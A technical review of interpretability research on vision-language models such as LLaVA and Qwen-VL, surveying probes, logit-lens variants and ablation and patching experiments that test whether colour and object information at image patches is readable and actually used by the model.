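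Another option is to compare the model with its underlying language model from before image training. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) does this alongside a random-model control, though its inputs were code for drawing shapes instead of images. Shape counts were no easier to read from the vision-trained models than from the text-only ones. The equivalent test for LLaVA would run the same visual tokens through the original Vicuna.

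### Objects in unusual colours

A probe can pass all these controls and still output an object's typical colour instead of the colour shown. Testing it on recoloured photographs can reveal this. If a probe trained on ordinary photographs outputs "red" for the blue strawberry mentioned earlier, it is responding to the object's identity.

In the grey-image experiments, Chen and colleagues measured how closely the colour probe's predictions followed object identity. They counted a match when the predicted colour was typical of the object predicted by a separate probe, even if the object prediction was wrong. For example, classifying a grey lime as a lemon and predicting yellow counted as a match. In four of the five encoders, the match rate reached about 55% to 65% in later layers.

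Removing colour cues from an image takes more than turning it grey. When the researchers turned images grey without changing their brightness, probes on four sizes of the DINOv2 encoder predicted objects' typical colours with 46% to 52% accuracy. Evening out the brightness as well lowered accuracy by four to five percentage points, presumably because yellow things, for example, tend to be lighter than brown ones.

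With synthetic scenes, one can train the probe on red cubes and blue spheres and test it on blue cubes and red spheres, with no recolouring. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same principle to position. Its training images covered every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, and its test images combined those coordinates in new ways.

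### VELens: a probe built on word ranks

Veikherman and colleagues turned the rank score from the logit-lens section into a probe called VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), which they published in October 2026. The rank score is the fraction of the 40 rival colour tokens that rank below the target colour.

Suppose "red" outranks 40, 36 and 32 of its 40 rivals at three patches of the car. The scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if all 44 tokens were in random order, the best of the four forms of "red" would still outrank any given rival four times out of five, for an average score of 0.8. In practice the forms of one word probably rank close together, which would bring the chance level down towards 0.5.

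Labelled examples are therefore necessary to establish what counts as strong evidence. VELens uses logistic regression, which gives each layer's average score $S_l$ a weight $a_l$:

$$P(\text{red})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{l}a_l\,S_l\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a model with two layers, the regression might have weights of 2 and 10, and $b=-10$. If "red" scores 0.85 and 0.95 at the car, the weighted sum plus $b$ is 1.2 and the probability is 77%. If "blue" scores 0.80 and 0.60, the total is −2.4 and the probability is 8%. In the real models the regression has about thirty weights, compared with 4,096 for each colour in an ordinary probe, so it is far less able to memorise its training examples.

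The table gives the ROC-AUC on test images for LLaVA-1.6-7B, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The colour test had 1,280 cases.

| Readout | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| VELens, separate regression per value | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| VELens, one shared regression | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Linear classifiers on hidden states | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
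| Word confidence | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 |
| Attention from the question | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.73 |

The word confidence method, from the logit-lens section, uses only the colour word's highest probability. The attention method measures how strongly the colour word in the question attends to those patches.

VELens, which uses borrowed weights, can beat a fitted linear classifier, perhaps partly because labels are scarce. A classifier has to learn thousands of weights for each colour, while VELens already has a direction for each word. With fewer training examples, VELens did better than the other methods at every size tested, and it still worked well with a few dozen examples per class. VELens also combines all layers, whereas each linear classifier receives only one, so its advantage may not come entirely from ranking. Veikherman and colleagues describe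 the two methods as comparable on Qwen2.5-VL.

Shape was the hardest property in both models. The researchers point out that a small piece of a red wooden table can show its colour and material, but a viewer has to see the edge to know whether the table is round.

VELens can also test for a colour that was missing from its training labels. The researchers left out one value at a time, such as purple, and trained on the others. The shared regression did better on the missing value than an average of the separate regressions, and both did better than the corresponding confidence and attention methods. An ordinary linear classifier cannot test for a missing colour, because it has no weights for purple until it is trained on labelled purple objects. The colour is new only to the regression, though, because the model's vocabulary already contains a vector for "purple".

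The researchers also trained a separate classifier on each layer's score to see how evidence develops with depth. Evidence generally grew stronger towards the later layers, but the pattern depended on the model and the property. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence of material was already clear in early layers, while colour and object evidence rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, object evidence increased more gradually.

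Colour can be linearly readable long before its late rise in the VELens curve, which shows when colour becomes expressed in vocabulary. The probes in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* could already read colour at the connector's output in the same Qwen model, although from much simpler images.

All the methods in the table use the model's internal states or attention, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the 0.97 depends on the language model. Two simple baselines would help: one given only the average pixel colour of the object's region, and one given only the object's name, since yellow is a good guess for any banana.

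### Probes for the whole image

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-NeXT to sort images into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They averaged the hidden states over all image positions and trained one probe per layer. Accuracy was high throughout the language model and similar to that of classifiers trained on the outputs of dedicated image models.

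This shows that the average state keeps enough information to distinguish many kinds of object. It does not show where in the image that information is, because the probe receives one vector for the whole image. The study also has no colour probe. The scores only match those of good image encoders, so they are not evidence that the language model made the categories easier to read.

The probes in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* read each position separately instead of averaging across positions. In Molmo, they predict the image's most common colour and the number of objects, among other properties. The synthetic images contained between 1 and 200 shapes in up to ten colours on a white background. The paper labels these results "linear probe performance", but each probe is a neural network with two hidden layers, so the scores do not establish that the properties can be read linearly. Hewitt and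 Liang's results suggest that such probes also need a memorisation control.

The probes predicted the number of objects with high accuracy from almost every position. The most common colour was harder to predict. For visual tokens, the scores hardly changed from layer to layer, which is consistent with the encoder having already spread this information across the image. A patch of plain white background can apparently carry information about how many shapes surround it. No probe was trained to predict a patch's own colour, so the results do not show how well it can be read.

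### Directions found without labels

One can also look for readable directions first and find out what they represent afterwards. Kitano and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, used independent component analysis (ICA) on the visual tokens of Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3. ICA finds directions along which the hidden states vary as independently of one another as possible:

$$s=B\,(h-\bar{h})$$

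Here $\bar{h}$ is the average state, and each number in $s$ is the patch's score on one component, or axis. Every axis is a weighted sum of the hidden state, like a linear probe, but the method chooses the weights in $B$ without labels. The researchers fitted 740 axes per layer and used object outlines, positions and pixel colours only to interpret the axes.

For each axis, they examined the 100 visual tokens with the highest scores. An axis counted as object-selective if most of these tokens showed the same category, and as position-selective if they clustered in an area smaller than one token. One axis in Qwen3-VL responded to broccoli and another to zebras, while others responded to the upper left or lower right of the image.

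Object-selective axes were common in the shallow layers of all three models and less common in the middle layers. They became more common again in the deeper layers of LLaVA and Gemma but remained rare in Qwen. Position-selective axes became much more common in Qwen's deeper layers and changed less in the other two models. Where object-selective axes became less common, the model may still have kept the information about objects but spread it over several axes.

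The test for object-selective axes could count an axis as zebra-selective even if it responds to only one photograph, because a large zebra in a single LLaVA photograph can cover more than 100 patches. This is a particular concern with 740 axes for 740 photographs. The published examples do include several photographs per axis, and in Qwen, object-selective axes were still more frequent in shallow layers when the researchers fitted only 74 axes. Requiring the top tokens to come from many photographs, and checking the axes on new ones, would show whether the axes respond to objects or to particular photographs.

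The evidence for colour is much weaker. The researchers show only two colour axes and do not count such axes across layers. Both axes respond to black regions, which are also the darkest, so they may represent brightness rather than colour. An axis that responded differently to red and green surfaces of equal brightness would be more convincing.

The object results are harder to explain away, and they differ from the logit lens results. In LLaVA, single directions for objects are common in the shallow layers, where the logit lens rarely returns an object's name.

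## Where the translation from vision to words takes place

By the later layers of LLaVA, the hidden states of many image patches resemble words that describe those patches. The readouts give conflicting results for the early layers, and so support different conclusions about where this resemblance comes from. Three accounts could explain the resemblance.

On the ready-made account, the vision encoder and connector already produce word-like vectors, and the language model only reads them. On the gradual account, the vectors start out as visual features, and the language model's layers turn them into words step by step. On the readability account, the colour and the object are in the vectors from the start, and depth changes only which tools can detect them. The table gives each account's predictions for the patch on the red car's door.

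| Account | Prediction for "red" | Prediction for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | "Red" is among the nearest words at the language model's input | So is "car", and the model can name the car even if its layers never update the patch |
| Gradual | Every readout finds "red" more easily with depth | The same holds for "car", and the model needs its layers' updates to name it |
| Readability | A linear probe reads red about equally well at every layer, while lenses first find it at different depths | The same holds for "car", and a better lens finds it earlier |

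The translation may take place at different points for colour and object identity, because colour is much easier to read from pixels. It may also take place at different points in different models. In the encoder-free version of Gemma 4, for example, the language model's own layers have to identify objects.

### Colour information in the vision encoder

The ready-made and readability accounts both require CLIP to preserve colour information. It may not, since it was trained on captions, and many captions leave colours out.

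Chen and colleagues' results on colour photographs suggest that much of the colour information survives. Linear probes chose the right colour for about 76% of objects when applied to a small version of CLIP and about 82% when applied to SigLIP, far more than on grey versions of the photographs.

In CLIP-type encoders, the colour of the main object is easier to read than the colour of the background. *Beyond Color Geometry* trained separate probes for the two colours, using almost 8,000 small photographs. In encoders trained with text, the object's colour was easier to read by 12 to 14 percentage points. In masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, the gap was at most two points. A caption is more likely to mention a red car than a grey road, which may explain the difference. However, these probes read a vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses the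 patch vectors. A road patch's vector may still hold "grey" even if the whole-image vector does not.

The same study measured whether encoders arrange colours as people do. It showed them 330 standard colour samples and compared the distances between the resulting vectors with a model of human colour naming. In the encoders trained with text, agreement was high at the input and fell steadily with depth. A linear probe could still read colour from the later layers, because it needs red and orange to be separable but doesn't need the distance between them to match human judgement.

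CLIP's weights also provide evidence. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes them into pairs of directions and matches each direction with phrases, without using any images. Some pairs contrast colours, such as yellow with blue, and the matching phrases include "prussian blue" and "royal purple". CLIP therefore has weights that process colour specifically, although the weights alone do not show how much colour information reaches a given patch.

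### Which visual tokens resemble words at the input

The most direct test of the ready-made account is to read the connector's output before the language model changes it. Fan, Tong and colleagues did this in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (March 2026), using EmbedLens, a version of the embedding lens.

Fan and colleagues first grouped similar image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, using 10,000 COCO images. About 30% of an image's tokens fell into one large cluster, whose centre was almost the same for every image. They call these tokens dead, and EmbedLens matched them only with punctuation and word fragments. A smaller group, which they call sinks, also hardly varied between images. Some sinks have unusually long vectors in CLIP, and others receive a lot of attention in the language model whatever the image shows. The remaining 60% or so, the alive tokens, lay closer to word vectors and varied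 with the image.

High similarity does not prove that the dead tokens are empty. The clustering accepted any token with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to a reference token. At that value, the part of a vector that points in a different direction can still be 44% of its length, since

$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.44.$$

This leaves plenty of room for colour information. Removing tokens gives better evidence. LLaVA averaged 52.7 on a set of benchmarks with all its tokens, 53.7 without the dead tokens and 52.8 without the sinks. Removing as many alive tokens as there were dead ones lowered the score to 50.1. The benchmarks therefore did not require the dead tokens, though a colour probe trained only on them might still find colour information.

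The 60% figure applies to LLaVA-1.5. Fan and colleagues found no such repeated clusters in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL or InternVL3. In LLaVA, a lens may fail at many patches because their vectors hold little information about the image, so LLaVA's percentages are hard to compare with those of newer models.

For object names, the researchers checked whether a COCO label appeared among the top five words of any visual token in the image. In the shallow and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, EmbedLens found more labels than the logit lens did. Some object names were already readable at the input, as the ready-made account predicts.

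Only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box returned the object's label at the input. The share rose to about 10% after layer 7 and then stayed there. Both shares are probably too low, because boxes include some background and a token that returns "vehicle" for a car counts as a failure. But these problems affect every layer, so they do not explain the fivefold rise. Something in the first seven layers brings the patches closer to the right input words.

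### One object in one patch

To find out how much a single token can hold, Fan and colleagues made 70 images in which an object or a piece of text fits exactly into one patch. They asked the model what the object or text was, what colour it was and how many there were.

The model recognised only six objects, although there were 30 object images. For five of the six, it also gave the right colour and count. It could read short strings such as "Fu" and even "Jack", but it was much less accurate on strings that the tokenizer splits into several pieces, such as "gb".

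Fan and colleagues conclude that one token can hold an object's identity, colour and shape, as well as text. The test supports only part of this, because none of the three questions was about shape, and the objects and the text were in different images. Five successes also cannot show that tokens do this routinely.

The object covers one patch, but CLIP's attention can copy information about it into the vectors of the blank patches around it, so the model could read the identity from one token and the colour from another. Removing every visual token except the one that covers the object would test the claim properly.

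The colour errors suggest that neighbouring patches affect the model's answer. When a character and its background had different colours, the model often named the background's colour. In one image of the digit 9, the model answered "green", although EmbedLens found no word related to green at the digit's patch in any layer. Changing the colour around the digit changed the answer, but recolouring the digit blue did not. The answer came from the surroundings, so the readout at the digit's patch correctly contained no green.

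### Removing visual processing from the language model

If the connector's output is already word-like, the language model should not need to process the visual tokens further. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the visual tokens received no attention updates, or no feed-forward updates, though the text tokens could still attend to them. In other versions, the visual tokens skipped the language model's first layers.

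| Version | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Without one kind of update | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
| Without the other kind | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 |
| Visual tokens enter at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 |
| Visual tokens enter at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

The table does not name the two kinds of update because the paper contradicts itself about which one, when removed, causes the fall to 37.2. The main results attribute the fall to removing attention, and the appendix to removing the feed-forward updates. The paper's text follows the main results and argues that locating objects requires patches to exchange information.

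Either way, performance on general questions hardly dropped. This fits the ready-made account but doesn't prove it. Each version kept one of the two kinds of update, so the visual tokens still changed somewhat in every version. The researchers also retrained the models, which may have learned to compensate. And the translation into words could take place at the text positions. The final position can attend to the car-door patch, receive a vector that is not word-like at all, and turn it into "red" in its own later layers.

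The versions with late entry provide evidence against the ready-made account. If the connector could produce word-like vectors when required, it should have produced more of them when the tokens skipped ten layers. But the share of tokens that matched an object's name on entry was about the same for every entry point, and it rose over the layers that followed. The language model's layers, rather than the connector, seem to bring patches closer to object names.

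They do so slowly at first, partly because visual tokens have much longer vectors than text tokens. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only about one degree if it has length 50. When Fan and colleagues shrank the visual tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed them about as much as they change text, but the model understood images less well. They interpret this to mean that the connector learns to make the vectors long so that they pass through the early layers almost unchanged.

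### How the language model adds context to patches

A patch of brown fur could belong to a tail, an ear or a carpet, so naming a part of an animal usually requires context from other patches. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Findings of EMNLP, 2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues used this need for context to find out which part of the model supplies it.

They took 567 photographs of people and six kinds of animal, with outlines for 2,840 parts such as a cat's tail. At each patch of a part, they applied the logit lens and found the rank $r$ of the part's name among all $|V|$ vocabulary tokens. The score is

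$$s = 1-\frac{\log r}{\log |V|},$$

and each part receives the score of its best patch. With 32,000 tokens, first place scores 1, third place about 0.9 and 179th place 0.5.

The researchers then used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions. They cut the patches of a part off from the rest of the image in CLIP, in the language model or in both. Patches within the part could still attend to one another. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

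| Attention in CLIP | Attention in the language model | Part names |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | score of about 0.9 |
| normal | blocked | slightly lower |
| blocked | normal | most of the loss recovered |
| blocked | blocked | much lower |

In ordinary use, CLIP supplies nearly all the context that a patch needs, and the language model adds little. But when CLIP could not supply that context, the language model largely did. The smaller models behaved similarly but recovered less. Some parts needed little context. A person's leg, for example, remained fairly easy to identify even with both kinds of attention blocked.

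Despite this result, the language model may still be changing the patches, because attention knockout stops information from moving between positions but leaves the feed-forward networks running. In the normal model, scores rose over roughly the first 60% of the layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and blocking attention in the language model lowered them only slightly, so the rise does not depend on new context. It could come from feed-forward networks turning a vector that already identifies a tail into one that the logit lens decodes as "tail", which would fit either the gradual or the readability account.

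Takishita and colleagues also blocked attention in only some of CLIP's 24 layers. The 13-billion-parameter model recovered fully when they blocked the last six, but when they blocked the last 18, it did about as badly as when they blocked all 24. They infer that the first six layers extract visual features that the language model cannot replace. Their result doesn't seem to support this, because allowing patches to exchange information in those six layers made almost no difference. The context that the language model could not rebuild must come mainly from layers 7 to 18.

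The researchers also tried to identify the same parts with CLIP's own text encoder, and the scores were far lower than with LLaVA. Both methods start from the same vision encoder, so CLIP's image vectors must contain some information about the parts that its text encoder doesn't recover.

The study did not test colour, but the same method could show whether a readout needs context from the rest of the car to return "red" instead of "brown" for a shaded red door.

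### Signs of gradual change

Studies that compare image and text states directly support the gradual account. Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, trained several models on the same data. One placed visual tokens in the input sequence, as LLaVA does. Others fed features from the vision encoder separately into each layer, so the visual tokens never passed through the language model.

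In the LLaVA-like model, visual tokens changed smoothly across layers and most strongly in the later ones, whereas text tokens changed most in the early ones. In a three-dimensional projection of all the states, this model's image and text clusters started apart and merged by the final layers, while those in the other models stayed apart. The projection leaves out most of the differences between such long vectors, so the merged clusters may still be easy to separate in the full space.

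A small experiment in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) also found structure related to the word "dog" at visual tokens in deep layers. The causal mask prevents visual tokens from attending to the text after them, so that text cannot explain the result.

However, visual tokens may not need to approach the text cluster for a model to answer questions. One of Suharitdamrong and colleagues' alternative models fed the visual features into the language model's existing attention, and its visual tokens never approached that cluster. The model still did almost as well as the LLaVA-like model on general questions about images, but it did clearly worse on reading text and on video.

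The readability account best fits the colour results. Colour could be decoded with probes at the connector's output, and iLens recovered colour words early in Qwen3-VL, whereas the logit lens recovered them only near the end. The probe result in particular would be hard to explain if the language model had to create the colour information.

For objects in LLaVA, the evidence suggests that CLIP supplies most of the identity, which would explain why ICA found object directions in shallow layers. These early vectors are not quite word-like, since LatentLens matched them better with text from later layers than with isolated words. The language model then moves some of them closer to object names, as the rise from 2% to 10% and the late-entry results suggest. The gradual account therefore describes the change in form correctly, but it is probably wrong about where most of the content comes from.

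### When image information reaches the answer position

*How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks* (Yu and Lee, 2025) divides the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL into four stages. Yu and Lee probed the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer, rather than the image patches.

Researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to identify a dog's breed from the model's state as it processed a question asking whether the image showed an animal. They then changed the question and tested the same probes. If accuracy fell at a layer, the state there must have depended on what had changed. Replacing "show" with "feature" tested for sensitivity to wording, while replacing "animal" with "plane" changed both the wording and the correct answer. Asking for "1 or 0" instead of "yes or no" kept the decision the same but changed the required output.

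| Stage, as Yu and Lee name it | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | 10–20 |
| Answer decoding | 16–32 | 21–28 |

In LLaVA, changing one verb in the question lowered the probe's accuracy at layer 13 by about 40%. The state may still have contained the breed, because the probe was trained with one question and a different question may shift the state enough to cause errors. A probe trained on both questions might recover the breed accurately.

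None of these stages describes what happens at a patch, because the question comes after the image and cannot affect the patch states. When Yu and Lee place "lexical integration" in layers 5 to 11, they mean that information from the image and the question comes together at the last token.

Still, breed accuracy began to rise slightly in layers 1 and 2. Attention in layer 1 can read only the connector's output, so the language model could apparently extract some breed information before it had processed the patches much. Both the ready-made and readability accounts predict this.

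Yu and Lee attribute the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL to their language models, because a LLaVA version with another Llama-family model had nearly the same stages as LLaVA-1.5. But Qwen2-VL also differs from LLaVA-1.5 in its vision encoder and training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

### Does a late hidden state still describe its own patch?

All three accounts assume that the vector at the car door describes the car door, but in later layers it may describe the whole car or the scene. Counts, at least, can be read from patches that don't show the objects. Number words appeared at background patches in Neo and colleagues' photograph of apples, and probes in Molmo could read the number of shapes from plain white patches.

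Patches exchange information in both the vision encoder and the language model. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) notes that the content of a single token becomes more complex in the encoder's deeper layers. Some mixing is useful, since a patch of fur can be read as "tail" only with context from the rest of the cat. Mixing becomes a problem when information from the surroundings replaces the patch's own, so that a blue object in front of a green wall is read as green.

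Suharitdamrong and colleagues measured something close to this by treating the hidden states as a picture on the patch grid and using a Fourier transform to separate coarse patterns from fine ones. Strong fine patterns mean that neighbouring patches have clearly different states. In the LLaVA-like model, these patterns grew stronger through the early and middle layers and weakened sharply in the last few. Filtering out the finest patterns made the model worse at reading text and charts, mostly when the filtering was done in the middle layers. Patches therefore seem to keep useful local detail until late in the network.

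Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that ordinary training gives patches no incentive to keep their own content. Their remedy, Logit Lens Loss, is the added training term from the section on the logit lens, which rewards a patch on a cat for decoding to "cat". Its effect on a patch's last hidden state $h$ follows from the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\sum_j p_j\,w_j - w_{\text{cat}},$$

where $p_j$ is the lens probability of token $j$ and $w_j$ is its unembedding vector. Training moves $h$ in the opposite direction, towards the vector for "cat" and away from the words that the patch currently decodes to. If the patch decodes to "the" with near certainty, the step is roughly $w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{the}}$.

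The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Higher scores are better, except for pointing error. POPE contains questions about whether an object is in the image, and VQAv2 contains general questions.

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With Logit Lens Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between lens map and object (%) | 63.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| POPE, after training on similar questions (%) | 86.8 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
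| POPE, after training only on locating objects (%) | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| Pointing error on new kinds of object (pixels) | 7.07 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 80.5 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

The better maps are unsurprising, since the loss trains for them directly. The pointing result is more informative because it tests the model on new images and new kinds of object, and the model answers in text. The improvement on general questions is tiny, so the original model's poor maps did not mean it was failing to use the image.

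One reason may be that the loss applies to the last layer. No later layer attends to a patch's state there, so in the original model that state can decode to a comma without affecting the answer. The loss can improve answers only by changing earlier layers. To find where an unmodified model loses local content, one could recolour a single patch and compare how much its state and its neighbours' states change at each layer.

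## Testing whether the model uses what was read

A probe or a lens can recover "red" from the patch on the car door even if the model never uses that information. Suppose the patch's hidden state had only two numbers, one for the object and one for the colour, and every later layer read it with weights (1, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) would read the colour perfectly, yet changing the colour number would not affect the answer. In a real model, the answer might also come from a different patch that shows the same red.

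The 2026 LessWrong post *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a small informal study, describes a possible case in LLaVA-1.5-7B of readable information going unused. The author asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about 39 photographs without a lamp, and the model said yes every time. Yet at the image patches, the J-lens ranked "lamp" well below the objects that were there (median rank 111 against 16). When the author asked whether the image showed a lamp or, for example, a dog, the model chose correctly in at least 75 of 78 trials. The same readable information may therefore affect the answer to one question and not to another, so a test of whether the model uses it applies only to the kind of question tested.

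### Removing, blocking and replacing information

Researchers test whether the model uses what was read by changing something inside it while it runs and comparing its answers with and without the change. Ablation replaces the states of chosen patches with an uninformative vector. Attention knockout, which Takishita and colleagues used in their tests on body parts, leaves the states alone but stops other positions from attending to them.

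Researchers can also give a patch new content and predict how the model's answer will change. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one version of this test, called causal patching. The model processes two images, and the researcher copies the hidden states at one layer from the run on the second image into the run on the first. If the first image shows a red car and the second shows the same car in blue, the answer should change from "red" to "blue".

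| Procedure | Change | Result that counts against use | Other possible reasons for that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The car's patches get an average vector | The answer is still "red" | Neighbouring patches hold the same information, or the model guesses |
| Attention knockout | The answer position cannot attend to the car's patches | The answer is still "red" | The information takes a detour through other positions, or moves in other layers |
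| Replacement or editing | The car's patches get "blue" content | The answer is still "red" | The edit is too weak, or comes after the colour has left the patches |

A changed answer is not conclusive evidence that the model uses what was read, because unfamiliar vectors can disrupt the model in general. An ablation should therefore be compared with similar damage elsewhere in the image. Replacement gives stronger evidence if the answer changes to the new colour, such as "blue", because general damage is unlikely to produce that particular answer.

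### Removing the patches that show an object

Neo and colleagues ran ablations on LLaVA-1.5 with simple COCO photographs, in which the object of interest took up about 2% to 4% of the image. Because a model can often guess an object from the scene around it, they covered each object with noise and kept a photograph only if the model named the object in the original but not in the covered version. This left 4,318 photographs.

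They then replaced chosen visual tokens with the average visual token from 50,000 other photographs before the first layer of the language model. The model had to describe the image or say whether it contained the object. For a separate set of 100 photographs, the model answered hand-written questions such as "What is on the bed?". The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after the replacement.

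| Replaced tokens | Average number | Descriptions | Yes-or-no questions | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokens with the highest gradient scores | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 |

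The object's own tokens and those adjacent to them mattered far more than 40 random tokens, and more than 40 tokens chosen with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each token contributes to the answer "yes". Including the adjacent tokens more than doubled the losses. They probably carry information about the object too, so a readout limited to the object's outline misses some of what the model can use.

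Register tokens are background tokens with unusually long vectors. Earlier research had suggested that they store information about the whole image. Replacing them changed at most 5% of LLaVA's answers, so LLaVA probably does not identify objects mainly from that information.

The percentages for descriptions and yes-or-no questions seem to come from few photographs. Those for the object tokens all match a whole number of cases out of 39 (71.79%, for example, is 28 out of 39), although the filtered collection was much larger. With 39 cases, the margin of error around 72% is about 14 percentage points either way. The gap between object tokens and random tokens is much wider than that. In a second model, LLaVA-Phi, replacing the object tokens and those next to them had even larger effects, at 83%, 86% and 96%.

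Two features of the design probably exaggerate the contrast. The filtering removed photographs in which the model could name the object from context, so the losses would be smaller in ordinary photographs. The random tokens were also scattered, so every region of the image stayed mostly intact. Replacing a solid block of background of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

The ablation also tests something broader than a readout does. It removes everything that a token contains when it enters the language model, including colour, texture and position. The logit lens found object names mostly around layer 25, and the ablation cannot show whether the model needs those word-like states or only the visual information from which they develop. To test a direction $w$ that a colour probe has found, one could remove only that direction:

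$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

After this edit, $w\cdot h'=0$, so the probe gives every patch the same score. If the model still answered "red", that direction would not be necessary for the answer, though the model might read the colour from another one. Training a new probe on the edited states would show whether any colour information was still linearly readable.

### Copying states from another image

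Replacement experiments show that the information a model uses may extend beyond where a researcher reads it. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes of the visual tokens found information about the order of objects. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers copied tokens between images of coloured squares. They matched the colours in the copied regions so only the information about order changed.

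If the model used this information, its answer should have switched from the left square to the right one. Copying the squares together with the surrounding strip of background switched the answer, but copying the squares alone did not do so reliably. The information about order was therefore spread over the background tokens too. A researcher who changed only the squares might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use this information.

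The effect of a replacement also depends on the layer at which it is made. In the same experiments, the original square's score overtook the inserted square's at around layer 23. The paper concludes that colour and order had both reached the last token by that layer, so a later change to the patches would come too late.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied images in which the visible answer conflicts with the expected one, such as a blue banana. The researchers inserted hidden states from a standard run into the run with the conflicting image. Replacing only the last token's state left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, while replacing the states at all positions changed 60% to 84% of answers from the visible one to the expected one.

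The second result is less informative than it looks, because if every position at one layer receives its state from the standard run, the remaining layers repeat that run's computation and the output has to match. The researchers' separate test of image tokens is more informative about patches. In three larger models, replacing the image tokens alone had the full effect, so the computation after that layer still depended on them.

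### Writing a new colour into Chameleon's patches

The experiments so far changed whole hidden states. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports a test closer to the logit lens, because it used word vectors to change a colour. The test was run on Chameleon, not LLaVA, so it does not show that the same replacement would work on LLaVA's patches.

Each image contained two of the colours red, green, blue and black. The researchers chose one of the two regions and a new colour that was not in the image. From some layer $\ell$ onwards, they replaced the hidden states of that region's patches with a difference between two unembedding vectors:

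$$h_i^m = w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}\qquad\text{for every layer } m\ge\ell$$

Four colours give 12 ordered pairs, and each pair has two regions to change and two possible new colours, which makes 48 cases. After each change, the researchers asked the model which two colours the image contained. If the image was red and green and they changed red to blue, an answer counted as a success only if it included both "blue" and "green". At the best starting layers, the success rate was above 80%.

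The second colour tests whether inserting the vector for "blue" just makes the model more likely to say "blue" in answer to anything. With only one colour, this bias would look the same as a successful change of colour. But a general bias should also interfere with the answer for the untouched region, and the model would fail to name green.

The control does not rule out a more limited kind of copying, in which the model takes the word "blue" from the changed patches and "green" from the others without treating blue as the colour of a particular place. Asking which side was blue would test this, but Chameleon could not answer questions about spatial relations even without the intervention. The test uses only four colours because Chameleon did not reliably recognise others.

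This replacement shows that Chameleon can use a word vector at an image position as information about colour, but not that it normally represents colour this way. The experiment deleted everything else in the patch and held the new vector constant through the remaining layers, whereas ordinary states keep changing. In the same study's segmentation test, Chameleon's patches had barely resembled the correct words.

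### Edits with iLens and the J-lens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the isolated computation behind iLens to edit patches as well as read them. For a word $c$ with probability $p_c$ as the next output token, they start from its log-odds, $S_c=\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. The gradient $g_c$ shows how each number in the hidden state $h$ affects this score. To reach a target $S^*$, they compute

$$\tilde h = h+\frac{S^*-S_c(h)}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2+\epsilon}\,g_c,$$

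where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose "blue" has a score of −2 and the target probability is 99%, which corresponds to a score of about 4.6. If the gradient has length 2, the edit adds 6.6 / 4 = 1.65 times the gradient. The method first lowers the old word towards 1% and then raises the new one towards 99%. The edited state then goes back into the ordinary model, with attention fully restored.

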